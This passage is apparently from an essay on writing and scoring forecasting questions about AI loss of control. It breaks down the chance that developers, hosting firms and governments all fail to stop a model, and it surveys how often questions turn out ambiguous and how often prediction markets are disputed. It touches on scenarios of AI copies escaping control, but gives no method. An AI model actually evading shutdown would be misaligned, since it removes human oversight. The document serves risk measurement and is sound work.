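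The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. That gives everyone a score within months, but it rewards agreement, and a group can agree on something false. Another approach is to divide the outcome into steps and score the steps that people would survive. For instance, a forecaster might think there is a 15% chance that a developer can't stop its model for 72 hours, a 10% chance that hosting firms then can't stop it either, and a 20% chance that governments can't stop it after that. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance that none of them can stop it.

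The panel can score the 15%, and perhaps the 10% if there are enough incidents, but the 20% remains a guess. Readers can at least see which number is the guess, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about the earlier steps deserves less trust on the last one.

### How often questions turn out ambiguous

Evidence suggests that a few percent of carefully written questions fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions on current events. An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of them and had to void three, and the researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions would have to be voided overall. The historical rate on Metaculus, where people write the questions, is about 8%. Other expert forecasters read 149 of the AI-written questions and judged 12 (8%) ambiguous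 or otherwise flawed.

All three voided questions failed because the data wasn't available. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish what the other two needed. Questions about loss of control are much more likely to have this problem. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, so 4% to 8% is probably too low for questions like the five drafts.

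Formal disputes are rarer. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports that traders challenged the result of 1,634 out of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%, on Polymarket, where people bet real money. This rate is hard to compare with the other two because many of those markets are on questions that leave little to argue about, such as the price of a cryptocurrency over 15 minutes.

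Their findings on wording are more useful. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source for the result as for markets that used an automatic data feed. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. These are correlations, and difficult subjects may need difficult rules. The findings are still a reason to keep rules short and to be wary of drafts like these, which need a page of definitions before the first question.

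Good wording can't prevent every dispute. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell from the rules alone which Polymarket events would end in a dispute, and found only weak signals. Most disputes seemed to arise from what happened afterward, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a US rescue operation didn't meet its criteria. The traders who bet on "no" understood the events but lost because they misjudged how the rules would apply to them.

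Draft questions are worth testing on real incidents before anyone forecasts, because someone writing about "a copy" in June 2026 was unlikely to imagine 1,200 agents passing their work along in shifts.

### Whether precise questions miss the point

One objection to the draft questions is that they don't measure what people fear, which is losing their jobs, their freedom or their lives to machines they can't stop. A question about whether a copy of GPT-6 Astra is out of bounds for 72 hours could resolve yes because of a harmless agent on a forgotten server, and none of the drafts would capture gradual disempowerment.

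The objection is correct that no single specific question captures what people care about, but a vague question doesn't either. A vague question only looks more relevant because each reader can take it to be about whatever they fear.

It also makes sense to ask the broad question as well, unscored, and then find out how much the precise one bears on it. Suppose a forecaster gives question 2 a 40% chance of resolving yes. The forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 8% if it does and at 3% if it doesn't, which makes 5% overall. For this person, question 2 is a useful warning sign, because a yes would raise their estimate by more than half. If they gave 5% in both cases, question 2 would have nothing to do with what worries them, and they should write a different one. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might choose this: *Before 2029, will any national government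 run its tax office for a week with its AI systems switched off, to check that it still can?*
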